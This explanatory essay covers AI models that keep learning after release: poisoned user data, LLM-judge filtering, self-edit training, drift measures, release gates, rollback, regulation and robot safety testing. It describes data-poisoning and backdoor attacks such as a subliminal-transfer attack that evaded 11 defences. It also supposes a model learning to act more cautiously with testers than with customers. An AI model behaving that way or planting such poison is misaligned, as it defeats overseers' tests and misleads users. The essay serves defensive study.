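Other methods limit how much damage a user can do without requiring the company to decide who is a troll. The simplest is to cap how many conversations it trains on from each account. If the cap is ten, someone who wants to plant 250 conversations needs 25 accounts, which are easy to get where accounts are free but much harder where each needs a company contract.

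A trimmed average discards the most extreme values before averaging. Suppose ten users teach a chatbot how rude to be, and their examples score 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10 for rudeness. The ordinary average is 1.9, nearly twice what it would be without the troll's 10. If the developer drops the highest score and one of the lowest, the average falls to 1.125. A developer could also calculate how much each user's data would change each of the model's weights, then drop the largest and smallest changes to each weight before averaging the rest.

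Trimming outliers protects well against trolls who want to make a chatbot rude in general, provided there are fewer of them than the developer trims. It protects much less against a backdoor, because the attacker's values are the normal ones among examples that contain the trigger phrase.

Trimming can also fail because poisoned examples aren't always outliers. One version drops the examples with the highest loss, those the model predicts worst, in the hope that poison is harder to learn than honest data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1 per cent of which taught the model to refuse requests. It reports that removing half of the data removed 48 per cent of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. Refusals were easier for the model to learn than ordinary answers, so their loss didn't stand out.

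### Labels written by other models

Companies increasingly use a language model to label data or judge whether an item is safe. People write the instructions and the model applies them to every item, even across 10 million conversations. A model can also take context into account better than a list of banned words can. For example, a model given the question along with Tay's reply, "It was made up", could identify what was wrong with it.

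However, a judge can only remove what it can recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer everyday questions briefly. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to Britain, then trained other models on what was left, such as the answer "59°" to a question about converting 15 degrees Celsius. Those models began to express fondness for the United Kingdom. The researchers tested 11 defences on the data, including a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and a method that reworded every answer. None stopped the attack consistently, though some of them stopped more ordinary attacks.

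One user among millions would struggle to carry out this attack, because every training example in the main experiments was poisoned, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. The attack would be a more realistic danger for a company that trained one model on answers written by another. Human reviewers would do no better than software at catching it, because they would see nothing wrong with "59°".

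The premise that only people can reliably keep bad data out therefore looks wrong for crude abuse, which software can catch in quantities too large for people to read. Neither people nor software seem able to remove all well-hidden poisoned data, so it is doubtful that people can reliably keep it out. The conclusion that learning from users is risky still largely holds, though not because machines have replaced a human check that used to work.

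### When a model writes its own training data

A model could also learn from text that it writes itself, which seems to leave even less for people to do. The best-known example is SEAL, a method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it, which the researchers call a self-edit.
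2. Ordinary fine-tuning, using a LoRA add-on, trains a copy of the model on that list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers' program compares several self-edits by how well the resulting copies answer.
5. Further training makes the model more likely to write self-edits like the best ones.

Before training on the passage, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised that only to 33.5 per cent. Self-edits raised it to 39.7 per cent before the model was trained to write them, and to 47.0 per cent afterwards. That was slightly above the 46.3 per cent achieved with text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

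People still chose the passages, wrote the questions and correct answers, asked for implications rather than some other kind of text, and designed the update. Selection in SEAL also depends on how well a copy of the model learned the passage, not on whether the passage was true. If the method were given false passages with matching questions, it would presumably become good at teaching falsehoods. Someone would still have to choose trustworthy sources, which takes the least effort of the six jobs.

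Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, so that SEAL could learn from text that comes without questions. That would remove one of the remaining human checks, and they say that methods in which a model provides its own rewards are limited by its current ability to judge. Scoring a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so scoring one for each of 10 million conversations a day would take between 83,000 and 125,000 hours of computing daily. As they made a series of updates, the model also gradually got worse at the earlier passages.

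A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), gave a newer model more freedom by letting it write the instructions for making training data and choose some training settings. In this small test, the model's accuracy peaked at 45.1 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the best instructions written by people, though it beat a weaker set of human instructions. The model's proposals also quickly became similar, and showing it a record of its best and worst earlier attempts could speed this up.

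### A proposal to automate the curator

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) think that dependence on human curation is itself the fault to correct. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, they say that today's AI has "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect the data, clean it and decide the order of training. When the world differs from the data, the system can't adapt, and the experts have to build a new one. Children, by contrast, decide for themselves what to look at and whom to copy.

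The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls the other two. System M would in effect do the curating, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to decide what to learn from, when to explore and which memories to replay. People would build only the simulated environments and a fitness function that scores how well a system did over its whole simulated life. A process like evolution would use those scores to improve System M over many lives, but System M would stay fixed during each one.

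Under the proposal, people would judge the rule that chooses the data rather than the data itself. If System M stayed fixed, testers could study it before release, as they do with a frozen model. But a mistake in the fitness function could affect everything the system later chose to learn. Dupoux and colleagues recognise a conflict between adaptability and control, and suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it. They also warn that internal signals can mislead. Animals, for example, evolved to reproduce, but they act on signals such as pleasure, which can lead to addiction.

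A system that seeks out what it predicts badly will learn quickly, but it will also pay special attention to a troll who says something new. A defence that drops these high-loss examples would discard some of the most useful lessons. Children handle this partly by judging how reliable the speaker is, and the authors note that current AI systems can't do so because other people choose their sources for them. System M would need something like the trust scores that Meta tested, but across a much wider range of situations. System M is only a sketch so far, and the authors think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

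### What filtering costs

Filters tend to remove unusual data, which can come from honest people. The score of 10 dropped from the trimmed average, for example, might have come from someone whose friends insult each other affectionately. Li and colleagues found that harmless rare examples can get extreme scores, and warn that a filter may change the make-up of the data by removing more from some sources than from others. The loss is worst for what learning from users is supposed to add, such as the names of a person's relatives or the vocabulary of a small profession.

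Human reviewers make mistakes too. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that people who oversee AI miss errors and sometimes add their own errors and biases. The problem is worse when reviewers are looking for something rare. If the 417 reviewers wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the honest conversations they read, they would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside two or three real ones. After a few weeks, whoever handled the alarms might well start dismissing them all. In a related failure, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

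Curation can also compromise users' privacy. If people review a 1 per cent sample of conversations, someone who talks to the chatbot once a day has a 97 per cent chance of having at least one conversation read within a year. Automatic filters expose less to people, but trust scores require the company to keep a record of who said what. The company could protect users by deleting their messages and keeping only the scores. But if it later discovered that a trusted user had been submitting poisoned data for months, it would no longer know which messages to remove from the training data.

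## Testing and reversing a model that keeps changing

No filter removes every bad example, so a developer whose model learns from users must be able to find bad updates afterwards and undo them. Developers of frozen models can already do this, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. This can also work for a model that keeps learning, but every change to the model makes earlier test results less reliable.

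### How test results expire

As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a model that learns after release is no longer the model that testers examined. Suppose CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It passes its tests and then learns live from programmers for six months.

During that time, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other programmers object when it refuses a request, saying they need the code for security work. Most are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with customers.

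This is only an argument about what could happen, but experiments have produced similar changes. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to tell gullible users from sensible ones, so it seems plausible that a model could learn to tell testers from customers.

The initiative argues that a model tested repeatedly while it is still learning would also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without getting safer. A fairly simple remedy is to copy the model, switch off learning in the copy and test that. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose test environments that suspend a system's learning at regular intervals for this purpose. However, the results would apply to the original only until its next update.

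Tests of frozen models also become outdated, though usually more slowly. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can do more when people give it better tools, more computing time or restricted data. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Tests of the model alone might not have revealed that ability. When the model also learns, testers have to account for changes in both the model and the resources it is given.

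### Bounded and readable updates

How quickly test results go out of date depends partly on whether updates are bounded, meaning they can move the system only a limited distance from the version that testers examined. Unbounded updates could eventually turn it into almost anything. It also matters whether people can read the updates, as they can with notes in plain English but not with a lesson spread across millions of weights. Both properties are matters of degree. A frozen model with one page of notes is fairly bounded and readable, whereas a model that adjusts all its weights after every conversation is neither.

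The size of the part that changes is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour can change. Alssum's team changed only a LoRA add-on to Llama 2, yet the model lost most of its refusals. Readable notes can also mislead a reviewer. Software-repair tips, for example, made a coding agent more willing to write malware. But people can test what difference each note makes by deleting it.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a single stored lesson. In a series of 40 tasks, the researchers froze an agent's collection of lessons after task 30, then compared how the agent did on the last ten tasks with the full collection and with one lesson removed. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds. If an agent does consistently better without a lesson, that lesson is probably harmful. But removing one lesson at a time could miss two that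 do harm only in combination.

For changes to weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four safeguards:

- drift bounds, which trigger new tests when a model moves too far from its tested state;
- update logs, which record what the model learned from use;
- separate parts for stable safety behaviour and for new learning;
- continuous certification, in which regulators watch the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

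The initiative admits that none of these is fully developed. Update logs look the most practical, although they conflict with deleting users' messages for privacy. Separating the parts is harder because a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities.

The initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal mechanisms. If they could identify, say, 50 features that produce refusals, software could check those features after every update and perhaps detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. Today's methods mostly describe static models, so this remains a research goal. Even if the features were intact, the model might not use them in every situation.

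### Measuring drift

A drift bound needs a number for how far a model has moved. One candidate is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible next token. For one prompt, it is

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) × ln[*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

where *q*(*y*) is the tested version's probability for token *y*, *p*(*y*) is the new version's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Two versions with identical probabilities have a divergence of zero.

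Suppose someone asks CodeBot for malware. The tested version begins its reply with "No" 90 per cent of the time and "Sure" 10 per cent. The new version begins with "No" 60 per cent of the time and "Sure" 40 per cent. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, 2026) tried this measure on three models with about a billion weights each. They trained each model on central bank statements, then school science questions, then arithmetic, using a single LoRA add-on. After each stage, they measured the model's average KL divergence from its original version on a fixed set of reference prompts kept out of training.

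| Model | Drift after science | Average accuracy | Drift after arithmetic | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.68 | 43.8% | 8.02 | 32.0% |
| Llama | 0.66 | 57.8% | 3.80 | 48.5% |
| Qwen | 0.37 | 61.0% | 3.27 | 59.1% |

Gemma drifted furthest and had the lowest accuracy, which suggests the measure is useful. But Llama and Qwen drifted by similar amounts during the arithmetic stage, and Llama's accuracy fell by nine percentage points while Qwen's fell by only two. A drift limit of 3 would have blocked both updates, as well as Gemma's first update, which raised its score on bank statements by 33 points.

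Across all the versions in the study, more drift was correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68). Among the versions with the subjects in reverse order, the correlation was only −0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that KL divergence can't yet be used to set the threshold for intervening.

The measure also depends on the reference prompts. If the malware request were one of 1,000 prompts and nothing else changed, the average would rise by only 0.0003. A backdoor would add nothing if none of the prompts contained its trigger. Paula and colleagues compared only the first token of each reply, so they could miss differences that appear later. The measure also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. CodeBot would drift whether it learned to write malware or to stop recommending an unsafe library. High drift is therefore a good reason to test a model more thoroughly,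 but a model with low drift still needs testing.

### A release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that an updated version must pass before users receive it. For CodeBot, the complete cycle might go like this:

1. The developer trains a copy of CodeBot on new data while customers go on using the current version.
2. Software runs fixed tests on this candidate, covering the skill it was meant to learn, its older skills and its refusals.
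3. If it passes, 1 per cent of customers use it for a few hours.
4. If the trial goes well, the developer releases it to everyone and saves the old version.
5. The developer monitors complaints, refusals and other signs of change.
6. If something goes wrong, the developer restores an earlier version and adds a test for the fault.

Testing the intended skill might seem unnecessary, but all three of Paula's models got worse at arithmetic after training on it.

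The tests should compare each candidate with the originally approved version as well as the current version. Suppose the gate accepts any candidate whose refusal score is at most half a percentage point below the current version's. Twenty updates in a row could pass and together lower the score by ten percentage points, which would take just over four days on a five-hour cycle.

The small trial can reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for. If CodeBot had 10 million conversations a day, 1 per cent of its traffic over five hours would be about 21,000 conversations. A fault that occurred once in 1,000 conversations would appear about 21 times, though someone would still have to notice it. A fault that occurred once in 100,000 would probably not appear.

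Some side effects are hard to anticipate. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a model that began to mention goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. This change was harmless, but few people would have thought to test for it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that developers usually calibrate their monitors on the released version. As the model changes, a monitor may raise false alarms about things the model now does well and miss new kinds of failure.

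Monitoring works better if the developer tests the same ability repeatedly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing it before the system learns something, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled later update. A single score at the end of a long history can't show when an ability appeared, or whether it disappeared and came back. The paper also recommends recording what the system wrote to memory between tests, any feedback it received, and any changes to its tools. With these records, CodeBot's developer could check whether a drop in refusals followed a particular batch of lessons.

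### What a clean test result shows

If a model passes all *n* independent tests, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than about 3/*n* of requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails on a share *p* of requests has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing every test, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

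| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures that could still occur in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1,000 |

So 3,000 clean tests support the claim "below 0.1 per cent", but only for the version tested. To apply the result to the next version, the developer would have to show that the update hadn't affected the behaviour in question, and drift measures can't yet show that. With a five-hour cycle, the developer would need 3,000 new tests for each version, or 14,400 a day. Software can easily put that many short questions to a chatbot. But if each test were an hour's work for an agent, the developer would have to run 600 copies at once to finish in five hours.

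The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions. Someone who knows the trigger for a backdoor can use it every time, so a failure rate averaged over ordinary requests is a poor measure of the harm that person could do.

Frequent updates also give faulty versions more chances to get past a gate. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 candidates a year. If one in 100 were seriously faulty and the gate caught 95 per cent of those, about one faulty version a year would still reach customers. An attacker who could keep trying might raise that number.

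### Cursor's rapid updates

Cursor has published two accounts of releasing models within hours of collecting data from users. Both describe the company's own products, and neither includes data that outsiders could use to check its claims.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

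0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so Tab should make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent. According to Jain, the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to ignore far fewer bad ones.

Cursor took between one and a half and two hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Jain explains that the training method needs data from the version it is improving, so the data loses value once the weights change. This gives the company a reason to keep testing short, since every hour of testing delays the next round of useful data. Jain describes no tests between training and release. Skipping such tests may be a reasonable risk for Tab, because programmers see each suggestion and decide whether to accept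 it.

Composer can edit files and run commands, so a bad version could do more damage. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor tests each candidate version for significant declines, partly with its own CursorBench. They do not say how large a decline counts as significant, how many candidates have failed or whether the tests cover safety. Cursor discovered through monitoring that Composer had begun asking questions to avoid risky edits, so the earlier tests had apparently not stopped this behavior.

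A five-hour cycle is also too short to reveal slow harms. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in that edit might go unnoticed for months. They expect agents to take on longer tasks and get less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge the finished work. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If each organisation had its own version, Cursor would have many more models to test.

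### When every user has a different version

A single shared model can be tested before release, but testing becomes impractical if a system learns separately for each user. A million personal versions would need 3 billion tests per round to support the claim that each one fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Such a system is also hard to test in advance if it relies on stored memory. Testers can invent individual memories, but they would find it difficult to invent months of connected events like those the system will encounter in use.

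Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour develops over time. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers, and record how each copy behaved by the end. They would use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a particular user's version is likely to change. The monitor could warn the developer before that version became unsafe.

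Such predictions may be impossible. In weather forecasting, tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until long-range forecasts fail, and a learning system's behaviour might be just as sensitive to small differences in what it experiences. The system might also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. A single simulated history could therefore prove that a dangerous pattern exists, but no number of them could rule one out.

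Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that make prediction easier. A system could stop accumulating experience once predictions became unreliable, and a circuit-breaker could pause or reverse its learning when a monitor detected trouble. Nobody has yet shown that these proposals work for general-purpose systems. A cruder option is to reset a system to its tested state at regular intervals. A reset every 50 conversations might have kept Shao's refund agent safe, but it would have erased anything useful the agent had learned.

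### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring old weights is easy if the developer saved them, but it is hard to know how far back to go. If a fault were discovered after a month of updates every five hours, there would be about 144 versions to search. The developer could find the first faulty version in about eight rounds by testing the middle version, discarding the half that couldn't contain the first faulty one, and repeating. This works if the fault appeared in one update and stayed. If refusals declined a little with every update, there would be no first faulty version, and the developer would have to decide how much decline was too much.

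The developer of a model that keeps learning after release can save a copy of its weights every hour, but only the version from before release has passed any tests. To reverse a change, the developer must either return to that version and lose all the later learning, or test a newer copy while customers wait.

Going back to an old version removes good lessons along with bad ones. An old version of CodeBot might be free of a new backdoor but still recommend a library that programmers have since found to be unsafe. The developer could retrain the old version on the newer data, but the model would probably learn the fault again unless the developer first found and removed its cause. Finding that cause is one reason to keep update logs. The developer also needs to check the data collected while the faulty version was in use, because it contains that version's answers and people's reactions to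 them.

A developer cannot undo all of a model's effects. If CodeBot wrote insecure code for a week, restoring its old weights would not repair the programs that customers had built with it. Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, so it works well against frequent, minor faults but poorly against a rare failure that does irreversible harm.

### Which changes the law allows

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting one on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For many uses, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. If someone later makes a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment.

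Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that stage. Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A recruitment system could create such a feedback loop if it learned from the careers of people it had recommended and had no data on how rejected applicants would have done.

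The Act therefore doesn't prohibit live learning or require a new assessment for every update. A recruitment company could plan to retrain its system on recent applications, assess the effects in advance and make those changes without a fresh assessment. It couldn't use the same plan to start evaluating existing employees from video recordings. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, gives a similar case and says such a change would probably be a substantial modification. It also describes less certain cases, such as routine retraining that slightly changes how well a system works for different demographic groups. The provider can choose how broad its initial assessment is, and a broad one leaves more room for later changes.

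These high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

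In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Under a law from December 2022, a manufacturer can include in its application a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company might use images from a new scanner to retrain software that reads chest scans, and release the update only if it detects disease at least as well as the previous version. A significant change outside the plan would generally need a new submission.

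Both systems in effect approve a release gate along with the product. They suit narrow tasks, where a manufacturer can predict what the product will learn and measure whether it still works. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to fit into such a plan. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

Even a well-planned update to one system can cause problems in others that depend on its output. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. Its scores influence a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that determines when to alert ward staff. An approved update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes the distribution of its scores. The ward system was calibrated on the old scores, so its warnings may get worse even though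 nobody has changed it. A release gate for the first system would miss this problem unless it also tested the other two.

Liability can also be hard to assign when a system learns something harmful. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines an insurance agent whose use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The original developer had prevented such discrimination, and another company had adapted the model for insurers. The agent caused the change without intending it, and probably knew less than either company about how to prevent it. Regulators might monitor each user's version, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could threaten privacy. An update log would at least help a court establish whether the model discriminated when the agent received it or learned to do so later.

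## Why robots near people need repeated evaluation and new learning

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, which gives people some time to notice the mistake. A robot arm can injure someone as it moves, before anyone has reviewed the action. Unchecked learning therefore looks even more dangerous in a robot than in a chatbot. But there is also a stronger case against stopping a robot from learning, because it keeps encountering rooms, objects and people that its training didn't cover.

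Suppose a robot clears tables in a hospital canteen. Its policy, the learned rule that turns sensor readings into movements, comes from demonstrations in a few rooms with a few kinds of cup. Within a month the canteen may buy new cups and rearrange its tables, and a visitor may knock the robot's camera. After a year or two the brakes in its arm will have worn. Like the coding assistant that keeps recommending an unsafe library, the robot could become less safe without any change to its weights.

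Constant evaluation means repeatedly checking whether a robot near people is still safe where it is. People often confuse this with constant learning, which means changing the robot so that it is safe, and conclude that the robot must keep learning. But a robot that fails a check could instead stop, slow down, ask for help or wait for a batch update.

### How learned policies fail when conditions change

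Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. The tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated chores, and eight of the ten models normally succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed one kind of condition at a time. Three of the models show the range of results:

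| Condition | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Outside camera changed | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Lighting changed | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background changed | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time when the outside camera changed. But a wrist camera can also slip, and in another simulated benchmark, *RoboLab* (2026), success often depended on that camera staying close to its usual position.

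Fei and colleagues also changed some instructions, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in the scene. The models' success rate fell almost to zero, and they tended to reach for the original object. A bystander therefore couldn't rely on correcting such a robot's mistake by telling it to do something else.

Newer models do much better. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored 69.7 per cent with a changed camera, 66.0 per cent with a changed starting pose and 98.3 per cent with changed lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 96.75 per cent of the ordinary LIBERO trials and 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered versions. That model still failed about one in 30 ordinary trials and one in five altered ones.

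Tests on real robots show similar weaknesses. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a policy completed 49 of 50 trials under normal conditions, but only 11 of 50 when the camera's view was rotated by about 13 degrees. With the rotated view, it still swept up a cylinder eight times out of ten, but it failed every attempt to press a button or put an object in its place.

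Clutter can be just as damaging. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compared three policies on real tasks such as pouring beans and wiping a vase. In cluttered scenes, two existing policies completed 9 and 14 of 162 trials, while the researchers' own completed 94. Fei and colleagues had found that extra objects made little difference to five of the models they tested in simulation, but *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tested real robots, found that distracting objects did the most harm of the changes tested and lighting the least. The models and scenes differed, so these findings don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who relied on simulation alone might prepare for the wrong problem.

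The results on lighting are harder to interpret. RoboLab's simulated robots succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time even when brightness changed by a factor of 500. *Mask World Model* (2026) tested its new method on real robots, which succeeded only 56.3 per cent of the time in brighter or dimmer light. The policy that did badly with a rotated camera had only three fewer successes in 50 attempts when the light fell from about 300 to 27 lux.

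*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a real robot arm over 80 trials, in normal light and in about one eleventh as much light. The cameras compensated automatically, so the images were barely darker. A policy can therefore seem robust to dim light when the images it receives have hardly changed. This may also have happened in the 27-lux test, which measured the light in the room with a phone's light meter.

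All these studies measured unfinished tasks rather than injuries. A robot that misses a cup by five centimetres usually hurts nobody, and a slow, weak arm could be clumsy and still fairly safe. But a robot that misjudges where a cup is may also misjudge where a hand is, and it may not detect its mistake. In *RoboLight* (2026), most failures under changed lighting began when the gripper closed without securing the object, and the robot then continued the stacking task with an empty gripper.

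### Why tests before release can't rule out rare injuries

Serious injuries from robots should be rare, and rare events take a very long time to measure, even if developers try to test a robot in every condition they can think of. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, works through this problem for self-driving cars. Its argument is statistical, so it holds however safe such cars have since become.

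RAND starts from human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car kills no more often than this, its developer would need about 3 divided by the death rate in miles without a death, by the same rule of three that applies to tests of chatbots:

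3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim. Making the claim about injuries takes far fewer miles. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

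The canteen robot poses the same problem. To show that the robot injures people less than once in a million hours of work, its developer would need 3 million hours without an injury. A thousand robots working around the clock could do this in 125 days. A large company could afford that, but the result would apply only to the robots it had tested and to places like the test sites. A small laboratory test proves far less, since even 20 trials in a row without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 14 per cent.

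Learning makes the problem worse because each change to the robot's policy can restart the count, as an update does for a chatbot. The rarity of injuries is therefore a strong reason to keep evaluating robots after release, but also a reason to avoid changing them often.

The developer could get answers sooner by counting near misses, such as the arm coming within ten centimetres of someone at full speed. If the target were fewer than one near miss in 1,000 hours, the thousand robots could log the required 3,000 hours without a near miss in a single afternoon. The near-miss rate would be a guide to the injury rate only if the two rise and fall together, and a new cup or a new kind of visitor could change that relationship. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need new ways of testing and that regulation would have to adapt.

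### What a robot can do when it fails a check

Worn brakes show how a robot can stay safe without learning anything. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at speed *w* while the arm moves towards the person at speed *v*. The robot takes *r* seconds to react and *b* seconds to brake. If it slows evenly, it must start to react when the distance between them is at least

*w*(*r* + *b*) + *v*(*r* + *b*/2)

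If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm moving at 1 metre a second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres before the arm stops. The robot therefore needs a distance of 0.89 metres to stop in time. If wear lengthens the braking time to 0.5 seconds, that distance rises to 1.31 metres. A robot that still used the old figure could hit a person it was designed to avoid.

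A weekly measurement of braking time would reveal the fault. Until a technician replaced the worn brakes, the robot could run at half speed, which would cut the required distance to 0.67 metres. Other checks could be just as simple. A sensor in the gripper could detect that the robot's hand is empty, and a fixed mark on the wall could show that its camera has moved.

A safe stop also gives people time to handle an urgent learning problem as an ordinary batch update. If the canteen robot can put down its tray and wait, its developer can collect examples of the new cups, train a new version and test it before the robot goes back to work.

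Stopping isn't always safe, though. A walking robot that cuts its motors on a staircase will fall, and a robot helping a patient out of bed can't safely let go. Such robots need a safe way to finish or reverse what they are doing, and they may have to adjust within seconds. Even then, the adjustment could follow a rule that engineers wrote and tested in advance, such as increasing the motors' force when the load is heavier than expected.

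Requests for help also take up people's time. If a hundred robots each ask for help four times an hour, and each request takes two minutes, answering them takes at least 14 people working without a break. People under that pressure may start approving requests without looking properly. If better training cut the requests to one every four hours for each robot, a single person could handle them all and give each one more thought. New learning can therefore make supervision safer, even when the robot could have stopped and asked for help every time.

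A robot also needs new learning to do a job that its current policy can't do. In simulated tests, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) found that a policy failed every attempt at all five tasks when two objects swapped places, and almost every attempt when a different kind of object replaced the target. A version that had also practised by reinforcement learning did no better. The paper concluded that practice alone couldn't teach the robot to handle new objects, and that it would need new demonstrations or experience of handling them. Letting the canteen robot teach itself while people eat might therefore fail where learning is most needed. Somebody would have to show it how to hold the new cup, so its training would again depend on human curation.

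The case for repeated evaluation is thus much stronger than the case for live learning. Every robot near people needs a way to detect that conditions have changed. It needs live learning only if it can't stop safely, no rule written in advance would work, and a tested update would come too late.

### What the robot safety standard covers

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The standard now includes ISO's earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three ways of working together under the new version:

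- in hand-guided control, a person moves the robot by hand;
- in speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a protective distance, much as in the braking example;
- in power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but limits on the contact keep it from causing injury.

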